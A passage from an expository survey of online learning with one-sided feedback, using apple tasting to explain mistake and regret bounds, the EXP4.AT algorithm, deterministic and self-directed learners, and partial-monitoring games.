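The theorem uses w = W(H), but the inequality holds for every w, and the learner can use whichever value gives the smallest total. An allowance of 1 needs no exploratory tastes. For the colour rules, it guarantees at most three mistakes however long the stream is, while an allowance of 2 guarantees at most 202 over 10,000 apples.

### Forcing mistakes along a path

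For the lower bound, the adversary uses blocks of identical apples, as it did for one good kind, but takes them from an apple tree. The class with up to four good kinds is an example, here over 10,000 apples.

The adversary picks an apple tree of width 4 and depth 200 that the class shatters, with kind 1 at the top, kind 2 on the next level, and so on. It presents each apple on its path as a block of 50 copies. As before, it labels the whole block rotten if the learner has at least an even chance of tasting one of the copies, and good otherwise. It then follows the branch for that label to the next kind.

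A rotten block costs the learner at least half a mistake on average, and a good block costs more than 25. The path can end in two ways:

- It ends after four good blocks. These alone cost the learner more than 100 mistakes.
- It runs to its full length of 200 blocks with fewer than four good ones. Each block costs at least half a mistake, so the total is again at least 100.

The path needs at most 200 × 50 = 10,000 apples. If the path ends sooner, the adversary fills the remaining rounds with more copies of the last apple. Some rule fits all the labels because the class shatters the tree. The best possible guarantee for this class is therefore between 100 and 404 expected mistakes.

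The tree lets the adversary use more than one good block. With one good kind, a good block ends the game because no uncertainty remains. In a tree of width 4, the rules that remain possible after a good block still classify later apples differently, so the adversary can punish the learner four times for refusing. It can therefore use more, shorter blocks, which doubles the minimum from 50 to 100.

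In general, the adversary chooses a tree of depth about √(w · min{T, AL_w}) and divides the depth by w to get the length of a block. Allowing for rounding, Raman and colleagues obtain

$$M(T)\ge\frac18\sqrt{\min\{w,L,T\}\cdot\min\{AL_w,T\}}$$

for every width w. At w = W(H) − 1, the dimension AL_w is infinite, so the second minimum equals T and the bound becomes one eighth of √((W − 1)T). This explains why the smallest width with a finite dimension decides the rate. One step below it, the adversary has trees as deep as the stream is long.

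When W is at least 2 and T is at least both W − 1 and the square of AL_W, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of 24. On shorter streams, AL_W can be the larger part of the upper bound, and the bounds can be much further apart.

### An "easy" class can still be expensive

Chase and Mehalel label the three groups of classes "easy", "hard" and "unlearnable". The labels describe what happens as T grows while the class stays fixed, so they can mislead someone with a particular number of apples to judge.

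Any finite class can be learned with at most a constant number of mistakes, though that constant may be as large as the class. A width-1 apple tree of depth d has d + 1 paths, and each path needs its own rule, so AL₁ is at most the number of rules minus one. The effective width of a finite class is therefore always 1, which gives the constant bound.

Suppose there are n kinds of apple and exactly one is good. The class has n rules, and AL₁ is n − 1. A learner with an allowance of 1 tastes one apple of each new kind until it finds the good one, or until only one kind is left, and so makes at most n − 1 mistakes. With an allowance of 2, it discards unfamiliar kinds and explores at random, which gives the familiar 1 + 2√T. A larger allowance only makes the bound worse. The guarantee is therefore the smaller of n − 1 and 1 + 2√T:

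| Kinds of apple | Tasting each kind once | Discarding and exploring, T = 10,000 | Better guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 201 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 201 | 201 |

With 50 kinds and 10,000 apples, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 49 mistakes. The adversary shows each of the first 49 kinds until the learner tastes one, calls that kind rotten, and moves on. If the learner refuses 49 of a kind in a row, the adversary makes that kind the good one, so all 49 refusals are mistakes. Randomizing helps only a little. The adversary can use 49 blocks of 204 apples and call a block good if the chance that the learner tastes any apple in it is below 0.8, which forces at least 39 expected mistakes.

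With a million kinds, the constant bound is useless for 10,000 apples, because even a learner that got every apple wrong would make only 10,000 mistakes. The adversary needs just 100 of the kinds for its blocks, so it can still force at least 50 expected mistakes, as in the unlimited case. In practice the class behaves like a hard one. Tasting each kind once gives the better guarantee only after about 250 billion apples, compared with 576 apples when there are 50 kinds.

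So whether an easy class can be learned with few mistakes depends on how the length of the stream compares with roughly n²/4. A filter that sorts cases by a handful of categories will soon have tried them all, but one that distinguishes a million combinations of features may never see enough cases for its finite mistake bound to matter.

The conjunctions of ten features, which seemed to require many mistakes in the previous section, are also easy by this definition. There are 1,024 of them, and AL₁ takes its largest possible value, 1,023, because the apples can be listed by how many features they have, starting with the apple that has none and leaving out the one that has all ten. Under the rule that requires exactly the features of a given apple on the list, that apple is good and every earlier one is rotten. Under the rule that requires all ten features, every apple on the list is rotten.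 Over 10,000 apples, a bound of 1,023 is worse than the 632 that the conversion gives. It becomes better only after about 26,000 apples.

For some finite classes, the best allowance lies strictly between the two extremes. Suppose apples come in a million shades from pale to red, and the rule is a single cut-off somewhere on that scale. There are 1,000,001 possible cut-offs, and the Littlestone dimension is 19. A class of cut-offs shatters any tree that has no more paths than there are rules, because the adversary can arrange the shades in order along the tree, as in a binary search. So to find AL_w, we only need to count paths. Over 10,000 apples, the guarantees are:

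| Allowance w | AL_w (false positives, at most) | Cost of exploring, 2√((w − 1)T) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,413 | 200 | 1,613 |
| 3 | 181 | 283 | 464 |
| 4 | 70 | 346 | 416 |
| 5 | 42 | 400 | 442 |
| 20 | 19 | 872 | 891 |

The effective width of this class is 1, and using that as the allowance gives the worst guarantee in the table. Allowing the full-information learner up to 19 false negatives (w = 20) reduces its false positives to the Littlestone dimension, but exploration then causes many more mistakes. The best choice is to allow three false negatives and accept up to 70 false positives.

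The best allowance falls as the stream gets longer, because the number of mistakes from exploring grows with T and the number of false positives does not. At ten million apples, the best allowance is 2, with an upper bound of about 7,700 mistakes. An allowance of 1, which makes the class "easy", becomes best only at about 250 billion apples.

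## What changes if no rule is perfect, the learner cannot randomize, or it chooses the order?

The mistake bounds in the previous two sections assume that some rule in the class labels every apple correctly. A learner that relies on this can fail after a single exception. Suppose the learner uses the four colour rules and tastes whenever any remaining rule labels the apple good. If it bites a rotten red apple, it drops rules A, B and C, because all three label red apples good. Only D is left, and it labels every apple rotten, so the learner discards the rest of the stream and never sees a label that could correct it.

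### Learning when every rule makes mistakes

The learner can avoid this by lowering its trust in a rule that errs, without dropping the rule. Raman and colleagues do this with an algorithm called EXP4.AT, which they adapted from work on feedback graphs, a wider family of problems with partial feedback. It takes predictions from n experts, which can be rules or anything else that predicts 1 or 0. Each expert has a weight. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. The learner also fixes a small number η, and each round goes as follows:

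1. The learner adds up the weights of the experts that predict 1. Call the sum s.
2. It tastes the apple with probability p = (1 − η)s + η.
3. If it tastes, it charges every expert that was wrong about the apple an estimated loss of 1/p. If it discards, it charges nobody.
4. It multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Step 3 makes up for the labels that the learner doesn't see. If p is 0.1, the learner sees the label one time in ten, and an expert that is wrong is then given a loss of 10. On average, this equals its true loss of 1. The learner can therefore estimate how many mistakes each expert has made on all the apples, including the discarded ones.

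Step 2 makes the learner taste with probability at least η, even if no expert recommends it. An estimated loss is therefore never more than 1/η, so before rescaling, one label can't cut a weight to less than about 37% of what it was. In the red apple example, most of the weight is on the three rules that call red apples good, so p is close to 1, and each of those rules loses only about a fraction η of its weight when the apple turns out rotten.

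Raman and colleagues' analysis bounds the expected regret by (ln n)/η plus a cost of at most 2η for each rotten apple and η for each good one. The first term is large if the learner shifts its trust slowly. The second covers the exploratory tastes and the noise in the estimates. The sum is at most (ln n)/η + 2ηT, which is smallest at η = √(ln n/2T), and this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[K]\le \min_j K_j + 3\sqrt{T\ln n}$$

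where K_j is the number of mistakes expert j makes. With 1,024 experts and 10,000 apples, η is about 0.019 and the regret is at most about 790. If the best expert makes 400 mistakes, the learner expects at most 1,190.

The bound is useless for an infinite class if every rule counts as an expert, because ln n is then infinite. But over T apples, a small group of experts can stand in for the whole class. Take any rule and run Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm on the labels that the rule gives. The algorithm makes at most L(H) mistakes, so a list of the rounds in which it goes wrong is enough to reconstruct all of the rule's labels. The learner creates one expert for each possible list, which makes about T^L(H) experts, and one of them always agrees with the best rule. Substituting this number for n gives the upper half of the result:

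$$\sqrt{\frac{L(H)\,T}{8}}\;\le\;R(T,H)\;\le\;3\sqrt{L(H)\,T\ln T}$$

Here R(T, H) is the regret of the best learner. For one good kind and 10,000 apples, it is between 35 and about 910. The range is the same for one rotten kind, because both classes have a Littlestone dimension of 1. The bound does not depend on the effective width, which separated these two classes when one rule was perfect. Helmbold and colleagues had left this agnostic setting, where no rule need be perfect, as an open question.

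The lower bound comes from the full-information setting, where regret grows as √T when labels are noisy, even though the learner sees every label. One-sided feedback can therefore increase regret by at most a factor of order √(ln T), so it affects regret in the agnostic setting much less than it affects mistakes in the realizable one.

Regret counts both kinds of mistake equally, so a learner with small regret may still eat many rotten apples. Suppose one expert eats 400 rotten apples and never misses a good one, while another eats no rotten apples and misses 401 good ones. The first makes one fewer mistake, so the guarantee compares the learner with that expert. Because of forced tasting, the learner also bites about 186 of the 10,000 apples even if every expert correctly calls them all rotten. Lowering the forced tasting rate η to 0.002 would cut this to 20, but it would raise the bound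 on regret from 790 to about 3,500.

### Exploring without a coin

The guarantees for EXP4.AT and for the conversion hold only on average, and an unlucky run can be much worse. A deterministic learner's bound holds on every run, and the learner has no random numbers for an adversary to predict. But it has to explore on a schedule that the adversary can work out in advance.

Raman and colleagues conjectured that every class learnable in the realizable setting has a deterministic apple taster, and Chase and Mehalel proved it. Chase and Mehalel's method extends a strategy for the class with one good kind, in which the learner discards the first 100 apples of each kind, tastes the next, and counts how often it has gone against each rule. They keep the same count for every expert and call it the expert's distance, which is the number of rounds so far in which the expert predicted 1 and the learner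 discarded the apple. The distance of an expert that is always right equals the number of good apples the learner has discarded.

The learner shouldn't wait for each expert's count to reach a fixed limit, though. If many experts recommend the same apple, tasting it is a good bargain, because a rotten label would eliminate them all at once. If only one expert recommends it, a rotten label would eliminate only that one, so the learner should wait longer. To balance the two, the learner gives each expert a weight of 2^(η × distance) and tastes when

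$$\sum_{\text{surviving experts predicting 1}} 2^{\,\eta\,\cdot\,\text{distance}}\;\ge\; n$$

After a rotten taste, it removes every expert that predicted 1.

With 1,024 experts and 10,000 apples again, η = √(log₂ n/T) is about 0.032, so an expert's weight doubles for about every 32 times the learner overrules it. If all 1,024 experts recommend the first apple, the learner tastes it immediately. If the same 512 experts keep recommending apples, the learner tastes one after 32 refusals. If only one expert keeps recommending them, it tastes one after 317 refusals.

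Each false negative, a good apple that the learner discards, adds one to the distance of the expert that is always right. Once that distance reaches (log₂ n)/η, the expert's weight alone is at least n, so the learner tastes whenever that expert predicts 1. The learner therefore makes at most (log₂ n)/η false negatives, rounded up, which is 317 here.

False positives are limited because the learner can pay for them only with weight that has built up earlier. A short way to see this is to track the total weight of all the experts, keeping each removed expert in the total at its last value:

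- The total starts at n, because every expert starts with a weight of 1.
- It grows only when the learner discards an apple. The experts that recommended that apple had a combined weight below n, and each of their weights grows by a factor of 2^η, so the total rises by less than ηn.
- After T rounds, the total is therefore less than n + ηnT.
- Each rotten taste removes a separate group of experts with a combined weight of at least n. There can be fewer than 1 + ηT such groups.

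The learner therefore eats at most ηT rotten apples, rounded up, which is also 317. Chase and Mehalel's own proof is longer and gives a bound of 6ηT. In total, the learner makes at most 634 mistakes, close to the 642 that the conversion guarantees on average with the halving algorithm.

Because the two limits are separate, a learner that considers rotten apples worse than missed good ones can choose a smaller η:

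| η | Rotten apples eaten (at most) | Good apples missed (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.032 | 317 | 317 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10,000 |

These limits hold on every run. The two columns always multiply to about T log₂ n, or 100,000, so cutting the limit on harmful tastes to a tenth raises the limit on missed apples tenfold. In the last row, the limit on missed apples guarantees nothing, because the stream has only 10,000 apples.

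If there are at least as many experts as apples, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than order √(T log n) mistakes. The adversary divides the surviving experts into about √(T/log n) groups and lets one group at a time recommend an apple. If the learner tastes the apple, the adversary calls it rotten, which removes only one small group. If the learner keeps refusing, every surviving expert accumulates many refused recommendations. At the end, the adversary declares one surviving expert to have been right all along, so every refusal of an apple that expert recommended counts as a mistake.

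### The extra logarithm

For a class of rules, the learner can use the same T^L(H) stand-in experts as before. This gives a deterministic mistake bound of order

$$\sqrt{L(H)\,T\log T}$$

in the realizable setting, whereas a randomized learner can manage 3√(L(H)·T). Some classes do not need the extra logarithm. When up to d kinds can be good, for example, a deterministic learner makes only order √(dT) mistakes.

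For other classes the logarithm is unavoidable. Chase and Mehalel show that for every large enough d, there is a class with a Littlestone dimension of order d on which any deterministic learner makes order √(dT log T) mistakes, provided the stream is long enough. They obtain it by chance. There are T different apples and T^d rules, and each rule calls each apple good with a small probability of order √(d log T/T), independently of everything else. With positive probability, the resulting class has these properties:

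- Each rule calls at least √(dT log T) apples good.
- A rotten label removes only a small fraction of the surviving rules, of order √(d log T/T), as long as at least T^(d/2) of them survive.
- The Littlestone dimension is less than 10d.

The adversary shows each apple once and labels as rotten every apple the learner tastes. If the learner tastes few apples, many rules still fit the results, and the adversary makes one of them the true rule. The learner discarded every apple that is good under this rule, so it has made at least √(dT log T) false negatives. To avoid this, the learner has to eliminate most of the rules, which requires tasting a number of rotten apples of the same order, and each of those is a false positive.

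The proof shows that such a class exists but gives no explicit example, and Chase and Mehalel leave finding one as an open problem. The constants are also large. The probability in the construction is 100√(d log T/T), which is below 1 only if there are more than 100,000 apples, so the result gives little evidence about whether a deterministic learner would do noticeably worse on a stream of 10,000.

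### When the learner has no coin and no perfect rule

The price of determinism is much higher when no rule is perfect. Since small regret is then out of reach for a deterministic learner, Chase and Mehalel bound its total number of mistakes instead. The bound depends on k, the number of mistakes that the best rule makes. The effective width again divides the classes into three groups:

| Effective width | Randomized learner | Deterministic learner |
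|---|---|---|
| 1 ("easy") | order k | order k |
| 2 or more, but finite ("hard") | order k + √T | order √(kT) + √T |
| Infinite ("unlearnable") | T/2 | T |

The first two rows leave out constants that depend on the class, and the middle row also leaves out logarithms. When k is 0, the number of mistakes on an easy class stays below a constant instead.

For an easy class, the learner still tastes whenever any surviving rule labels the apple good, but it drops a rule only after more than k false positives. With the colour rules and k = 10, a rotten red apple counts as one of the ten false positives allowed to each of A, B and C. To eliminate A, B and C in turn, the adversary needs 11 rotten pale apples, 11 rotten half-red ones and 11 rotten red ones, so the learner eats at most 33 rotten apples. It discards a good apple only if every surviving rule is wrong about it, including the best one,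 which happens at most ten times. Most of the mistakes this learner can make are therefore harmful, because it keeps the total small by eating almost anything that might be good.

In the middle row, the gap between the two learners is widest when k is neither tiny nor close to T. If k = √T, a randomized learner makes about √T mistakes, up to logarithms, and a deterministic one makes order T^(3/4). Chase and Mehalel's adversary for the deterministic case is simple. Take the class with one good kind, 10,000 apples, and a best rule that may make up to 99 mistakes. The adversary shows ten kinds of apple, with 1,000 copies of each, and calls every apple that the learner tastes rotten. It can work out in advance which copies the learner will taste, so it can choose the labels of the others to suit:

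- If there is a kind of which the learner tastes fewer than 100 copies, the adversary makes all the discarded copies of that kind good. The learner is then wrong about all 1,000 copies. The rule that names this kind as the good one is wrong only about the copies that the learner tasted, of which there are at most 99.
- If the learner tastes at least 100 copies of every kind, all the apples are rotten, and the learner has eaten at least 1,000 of them.

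With a perfect rule, one taste would settle the label of a kind. Here a single rotten copy might be one of the best rule's 99 mistakes, so the learner has to taste 100 rotten copies before it can be sure of the label. Randomizing helps because the adversary can't make sure that the copies the learner tastes are the rotten ones. If 900 of the 1,000 copies are good, a learner that tastes each copy with probability 1% will almost certainly find a good one.

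The gap takes a long stream to show up in the guarantees. The table compares what an adversary can force on a deterministic learner with what EXP4.AT guarantees on average, for the class with one good kind:

| Apples | Mistakes allowed to the best rule | Deterministic learner, at least | Randomized learner, at most (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 31,000 | 12,150 |
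| 100,000,000 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 | 139,000 |

At 10,000 apples, the two bounds are almost equal, so they don't show that randomizing helps. At 100 million, the deterministic learner makes at least seven times as many mistakes as the randomized one.

Chase and Mehalel's algorithm for the agnostic setting modifies the distance-based rule. Each expert starts with an allowance of k false positives, and its weight is 2^(remaining allowance + η × distance), so an expert that has been wrong about fewer rotten apples has more influence. The learner removes an expert only when that expert makes a false positive with no allowance left. The learner doesn't need to know T or k, because it can start with low guesses, double them when they are too small, and restart. This raises the bound by only a constant factor.

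### Letting the learner choose the next apple

In all of these results, the adversary decides which apple comes next. Devale and colleagues argue that this is an odd model of apple tasting, since nobody at a market has to buy a particular apple. An employer also reads all the applications before deciding whom to interview first. In their self-directed version, the learner sees the whole pile of T apples at the start, then repeatedly picks one to taste or discard until none are left. The adversary still chooses the pile, which may contain many apples of the same kind, and can wait to decide each label until the learner has made its choice.

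A learner that chooses the order can make far fewer mistakes. Suppose the rule is a single cut-off on a continuous scale from pale to red. An adversary that chooses the order can force mistakes in proportion to T. A learner that sees the pile can instead start with the reddest apple and work towards the palest, tasting each one until it bites a rotten apple and then discarding the rest. It makes at most one mistake, however many shades there are.

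In the realizable setting, three quantities decide how much the choice of order helps with a given class:

- The **VC dimension** is the size of the largest set of apples that the rules in H can label in every possible way. VC stands for Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who introduced it.
- The **∅-centred star number** is the size of the largest set of apples for which some rule calls them all rotten and, for each apple in the set, some rule calls that one good and the rest rotten. It therefore measures how large a copy of the problem with one good kind is hidden in the class.
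- The **self-directed dimension** is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner that chooses the order and sees every label.

Together they give four possible rates:

| VC dimension | Star number | Self-directed dimension | Mistakes in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Finite | Below a constant | A single cut-off |
| Finite | Finite | Infinite | Grow without limit, but at most in proportion to log T | A specially built class |
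| Finite | Infinite | Either | Order √T, up to a logarithm | One good kind |
| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | In proportion to T | All possible rules |

The class with one good kind stays at √T even when the learner chooses the order, because a rotten apple settles only the label of its own kind, so no order makes the tastes more informative. Choosing the order helps when one apple's label gives information about many others. With a cut-off, for example, one rotten apple shows that all the paler ones are rotten too.

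Devale and colleagues prove this with a pile of d kinds and d copies of each. With probability 2d/(3d + 1), the adversary makes one kind good, chosen at random, and otherwise it makes every apple rotten. The only sensible plan is to taste one apple of each kind until the learner finds the good kind or has tasted some number m of rotten kinds, and then to discard the rest. The expected number of mistakes is

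$$\frac{2d^2+m(d-m)}{3d+1}$$

With 100 kinds and 100 copies, this comes to 66 if the learner tastes nothing, 75 if it gives up after 50 kinds, and 66 if it is willing to try them all. No plan does better than 66. But the learner that tastes nothing misses 66 good apples on average and eats no rotten ones, while the learner willing to try every kind eats 66 rotten apples on average and never misses a good one.

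The argument depends on the copies, because if each kind appeared only once, the learner could discard the whole pile and make at most one mistake. The result also applies to a learner that must take the apples as they come, since a learner that chooses the order could always keep the order they come in. So it raises the minimum for 10,000 apples from the 50 given earlier to 66.

Seeing the pile does help a little with this class. The learner can taste the most common kinds first and stop at the point that minimizes the number of kinds tasted plus the size of the next largest kind. For that minimum to exceed 140, the pile would need at least 141 apples of the most common kind, 140 of the next, and so on down to 1, for a total of 10,011. With 10,000 apples, the learner therefore makes at most 140 mistakes, compared with 199 for the deterministic learner that takes the apples in the adversary's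 order.

### How many of the learner's own choices do harm?

For any class with a finite VC dimension, Devale and colleagues give an algorithm with separate limits on the two kinds of mistake. It ignores every rule that labels only a few of the remaining apples good, because if one of those rules is the true one, discarding all the remaining apples loses only a few good ones. It then tastes the apple that the most other rules label good, so that if the apple is rotten, it can eliminate many rules. When no other rules are left, it discards the remaining apples. If "a few" means √(VC·T·ln T), where VC is the VC dimension, the learner misses at most that many good apples and eats at most one more than that many rotten ones.

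With one good kind and 10,000 apples, each limit is about 300. The same proof works with other cutoffs. If the learner ignores rules that call at most 1,000 apples good, it eats at most about 93 rotten apples but may miss 1,000 good ones. As with the deterministic experts, the learner can eat fewer rotten apples only by accepting that it may miss more good ones.

This choice disappears at the two fastest rates, because the algorithms that achieve them make mistakes only by biting rotten apples, never by throwing away good ones.

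When the star number is finite, the learner first adds to the class every rule it can make by joining existing rules with "or". A joined rule calls an apple good if any of its parts does. In any finite class closed under this operation, apart from the trivial one, some apple is good according to at least 38% of the rules. (Péter Frankl conjectured that the figure is 50%, but nobody has proved it.) The learner tastes that apple and, if it is rotten, eliminates at least 38% of the rules. It discards apples only when all the remaining rules call all the remaining apples rotten. With a star number of 2 and 10,000 apples, it eats at most 48 rotten apples.

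If the self-directed dimension is finite too, the learner can avoid the logarithm. It simulates a learner that sees every label, assumes all the simulated predictions are right, and then looks for the first wrong one. Finding it takes at most as many rotten tastes as the star number. The learner then corrects that prediction and starts again, at most as many times as the self-directed dimension. The total is therefore at most the star number times the self-directed dimension. For a single cut-off both are 1, which matches the single mistake in the example above.

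Devale and colleagues had expected only three rates. They spent a long time trying to prove a constant bound for every class with a finite star number, until they learned through GPT 5.6 Pro, a language model, of a 1999 construction by Kuhlmann that rules it out. They adapted it to build a class with a star number of 2 on which the number of mistakes grows at least as fast as log log T. This growth is so slow that their adversary needs 3,263,442 apples to force an average of two mistakes. The upper bound for this class is of order log T, and nobody knows the true rate between the two.

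### Fixed labels and noisy labels

The learner can do slightly better if the adversary must fix all the labels before the learner starts. It tastes a random sample of about √(VC·T) apples and uses their labels to predict the rest. Devale and colleagues show that it makes at most 2√(VC·T) + 1 mistakes on average, which removes the logarithm from the bound. For one good kind and 10,000 apples, the learner eats up to 100 rotten apples in the sample and then makes at most about 100 mistakes of either kind on the others. Unlike the previous algorithms, this one chooses all its exploratory tastes before it has learned anything, so it can't skip apples that look dangerous.

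If the labels are noisy, the learner gains almost nothing by choosing the order. Devale and colleagues' learner takes the apples in an arbitrary order and runs EXP4.AT, with one expert for each way the class can label the pile. Its regret is O(√(VC·T·log T)), and no learner can beat a rate of √(VC·T). (Devale and colleagues quote the EXP4.AT bound as √(3T ln n), but Raman and colleagues' theorem gives 3√(T ln n), which has the same rate.)

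The learner does better than under the adversary's order only because it sees the pile in advance. Cut-offs on a continuous scale have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no learner can guarantee small regret when the apples arrive one by one. But a cut-off can divide 10,000 different shades in only 10,001 ways, so a learner that sees the whole pile first needs only 10,001 experts, and its regret is at most about 910. With that many experts, the forced tasting rate is about 0.02, so the learner can still expect to eat more than 200 rotten apples if every apple in the pile is rotten.

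## Why does it matter which action reveals the outcome?

In apple tasting, the learner gets its information by tasting, which is also the right thing to do with a good apple. Other decisions require a separate action to get information. A packing plant might ship apples to customers who never report back, and find out whether an apple was good only by cutting it open, which wastes it. The plant still chooses between shipping and discarding, and a mistake is as bad as before, but the plant's regret grows faster.

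### The loss matrix and the feedback matrix

Partial monitoring is the general theory of repeated decisions in which the feedback need not reveal the loss. Two matrices completely describe a finite game. The loss matrix L holds the learner's loss for each action and outcome, and the feedback matrix H holds the symbol the learner sees. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) studies the version in which the learner knows both matrices from the start. In each round the learner picks a row, the opponent picks a column, and the learner sees the corresponding entry of H but not of L.

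For apple tasting, let the rows be tasting and discarding and the columns be good and rotten:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}\text{good}&\text{rotten}\\ \star&\star\end{pmatrix}$$

The symbols in H are arbitrary labels, and they matter only because they can be the same or different within a row. The learner can't distinguish outcomes that produce the same symbol.

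This game has no hypothesis class, and all the apples look alike. Regret compares the learner with the better of two fixed actions, tasting or discarding every apple.

To find the better action, the learner needs only the difference between the two actions' losses. The loss from tasting is 1 lower than the loss from discarding if the apple is good and 1 higher if it is rotten. These two cases produce different symbols in the top row of H, so a learner that tastes an apple can calculate the difference for that apple without seeing the loss from discarding.

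A learner that tastes each apple with probability p can record −1/p when it tastes a good apple, +1/p when it tastes a rotten one and 0 when it discards. Like the estimated losses in EXP4.AT, these records are correct on average, so their sum estimates the total loss from tasting every apple minus the total loss from discarding every apple.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, give the general condition for comparing two actions a and b. There must be a number v for each action and symbol such that

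$$\sum_{c} v(c,H_{c,i})=L_{a,i}-L_{b,i}\quad\text{for every outcome } i$$

where the sum runs over all the actions c. In apple tasting, v is −1 for tasting and seeing "good", +1 for tasting and seeing "rotten", and 0 for discarding.

Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, use the seller's version, in which tasting a healthy apple wastes it. Swapping the names of the two outcomes turns their matrices into the ones above, so both versions have the same regret. They also point out that apple tasting is a one-armed bandit (a slot machine that a gambler can either play or leave alone) with shifted losses. If we subtract the discarding row of L from both rows, discarding always has a loss of 0 and tasting has a loss of −1 or +1. Regret stays the same because the subtraction changes the learner's loss and the fixed action's loss by the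 same amount in every round.

### Four rates of regret

Suppose a fraction q of the apples are good. Tasting has an average loss of 1 − q per apple and discarding has an average loss of q, so tasting is best when q is at least ½ and discarding when q is at most ½. Bartók and colleagues define an action's cell as the set of mixtures for which that action is best. Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border, which in this game is the single point q = ½.

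The growth of regret depends on where the learner can get the information to compare neighbours:

| Class of game | Condition | Regret of the best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best for every mixture, so no action has a neighbour | 0 |
| Easy | The learner can compare any two neighbours using only actions that are best at their border ("locally observable") | √T, up to logarithms |
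| Hard | The learner can compare all neighbours, but for some pair it needs an action that is worse than both at their border ("globally observable" only) | T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | For some pair of neighbours, no combination of actions reveals the difference | In proportion to T |

Apple tasting is an easy game because tasting is itself one of the two neighbours.

No finite game has a rate between these four. Antos and colleagues proved this for games with two outcomes, apart from some special cases, and Bartók and colleagues extended it to any finite number of outcomes. Their theorem did not cover games against an adversary in which two actions have identical losses, or in which some action is best only when it ties with others. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved the result for these games and corrected errors in the earlier proofs, so the table covers every finite game.

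### Three versions of one decision

The packing plant's problem has three actions: ship the apple unseen, discard it unseen, or test it. Antos and colleagues describe the same game as a spam filter that can ask its user for the correct label, at the same cost as misclassifying a message. With rows for shipping, discarding and testing, the matrices are

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}\star&\star\\ \star&\star\\ \text{good}&\text{rotten}\end{pmatrix}$$

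Testing always gives a loss of 1, and shipping and discarding never give a larger loss. When half the apples are good, shipping and discarding each give an average loss of ½. Testing, the only informative action, is therefore worse than both neighbouring actions at the point where they are equally good, which makes this a hard game.

If the plant can't test apples either, it has no information about which ones are rotten. Suppose the opponent flips a coin and makes the apples all good or all rotten. The learner gets the same feedback either way, so it misjudges half the apples on average, while one of the fixed actions is never wrong. The learner's expected regret is therefore T/2.

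| Version | Source of information | Growth of regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tasting | Tasting, which is the best action if most apples are good | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
| Paid test | A test that is never the best action | T^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 |
| No information | None | T/2 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

The numbers in the first two rows leave out constants, so they show only how the regret scales.

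The exponent 2/3 comes from a balance between testing too much and testing too little. Suppose the apples arrive in random order, and the learner tests n of them and then ships or discards all the others, depending on which was better in the tests. The tests cost n. They measure the average difference in loss between shipping and discarding, with an error of about 1/√n. If the true difference is much larger than that, the learner will almost certainly choose correctly. If it is smaller, the learner may choose wrongly, but it then loses at most about 1/√n on each remaining apple, or T/√n in total. Its regret is therefore about

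$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}$$

The two terms are equal when n = T^(2/3). For 10,000 apples, that means 464 tests and about 464 more lost through wrong choices, a total of 928. Using 292 tests lowers the total slightly, to 877, but it still grows in proportion to T^(2/3). If an adversary chooses the order, the first few hundred apples may not represent the rest, so the learner tests apples at random throughout the stream.

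Bartók and colleagues prove that no learner can beat T^(2/3) in any game where some pair of neighbouring actions is not locally observable. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, use an argument that also explains why apple tasting avoids this rate. Let ε be the average difference in loss between the two competing actions. The learner needs about 1/ε² labels to find out which is better. If it never finds out, it may lose εT.

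| Version | Extra cost of one label | Cost of finding out | Cost of never finding out | Worst ε for T = 10,000 | Regret at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple tasting | At most ε | 1/ε | εT | 0.01 | 100 |
| Paid test | About 1 | 1/ε² | εT | 0.046 | 464 |

If tasting and discarding are almost equally good, an unnecessary taste loses almost nothing on average, because the good apples nearly make up for the rotten ones. The loss from a test is the same however close the two actions are in value. Apple tasting's better rate therefore depends on good apples offsetting rotten ones, which a learner can't rely on if a rotten apple does it lasting harm.

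### When the price of a test matters

Lattimore and Szepesvári vary the cost of the test. Their spam filter can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know", and it sees the correct label only after a "don't know", which costs c. The regret depends on c as follows:

- **If c is 0**, the filter can always answer "don't know" and have no regret.
- **If c is between 0 and ½**, the regret grows as √T, up to logarithms. With c = 0.3, "don't know" is the cheapest answer whenever between 30% and 70% of the messages are spam. Its cell lies between the cells of the two guesses, so the guesses are no longer neighbours, and each pair of neighbours includes the informative answer.
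- **If c is exactly ½**, the rate is still √T, even though "don't know" is best only when exactly half the messages are spam, and then only in a tie with the two guesses.
- **If c is above ½**, "don't know" is never best and the rate is T^(2/3).

The earlier theorem left out some cases, including c = ½. In this case, the informative action is useful only for comparing its two neighbours, and Lattimore and Szepesvári show that choosing it at a fixed rate isn't enough to achieve √T regret. Their algorithm chooses it often while both neighbours are still in contention, and rarely once it has almost stopped choosing one of them.

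The rate changes abruptly at c = ½, but the loss over a fixed number of messages changes gradually. With c = 0.51 and 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a filter that always answers "don't know" loses 5,100, compared with 5,000 for always making the same guess. The extra 100 is no more than the √T lost in the easy game. Over a million messages the extra loss is 10,000, ten times √T, so the filter has to limit how often it answers "don't know".

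### Partial information from every action

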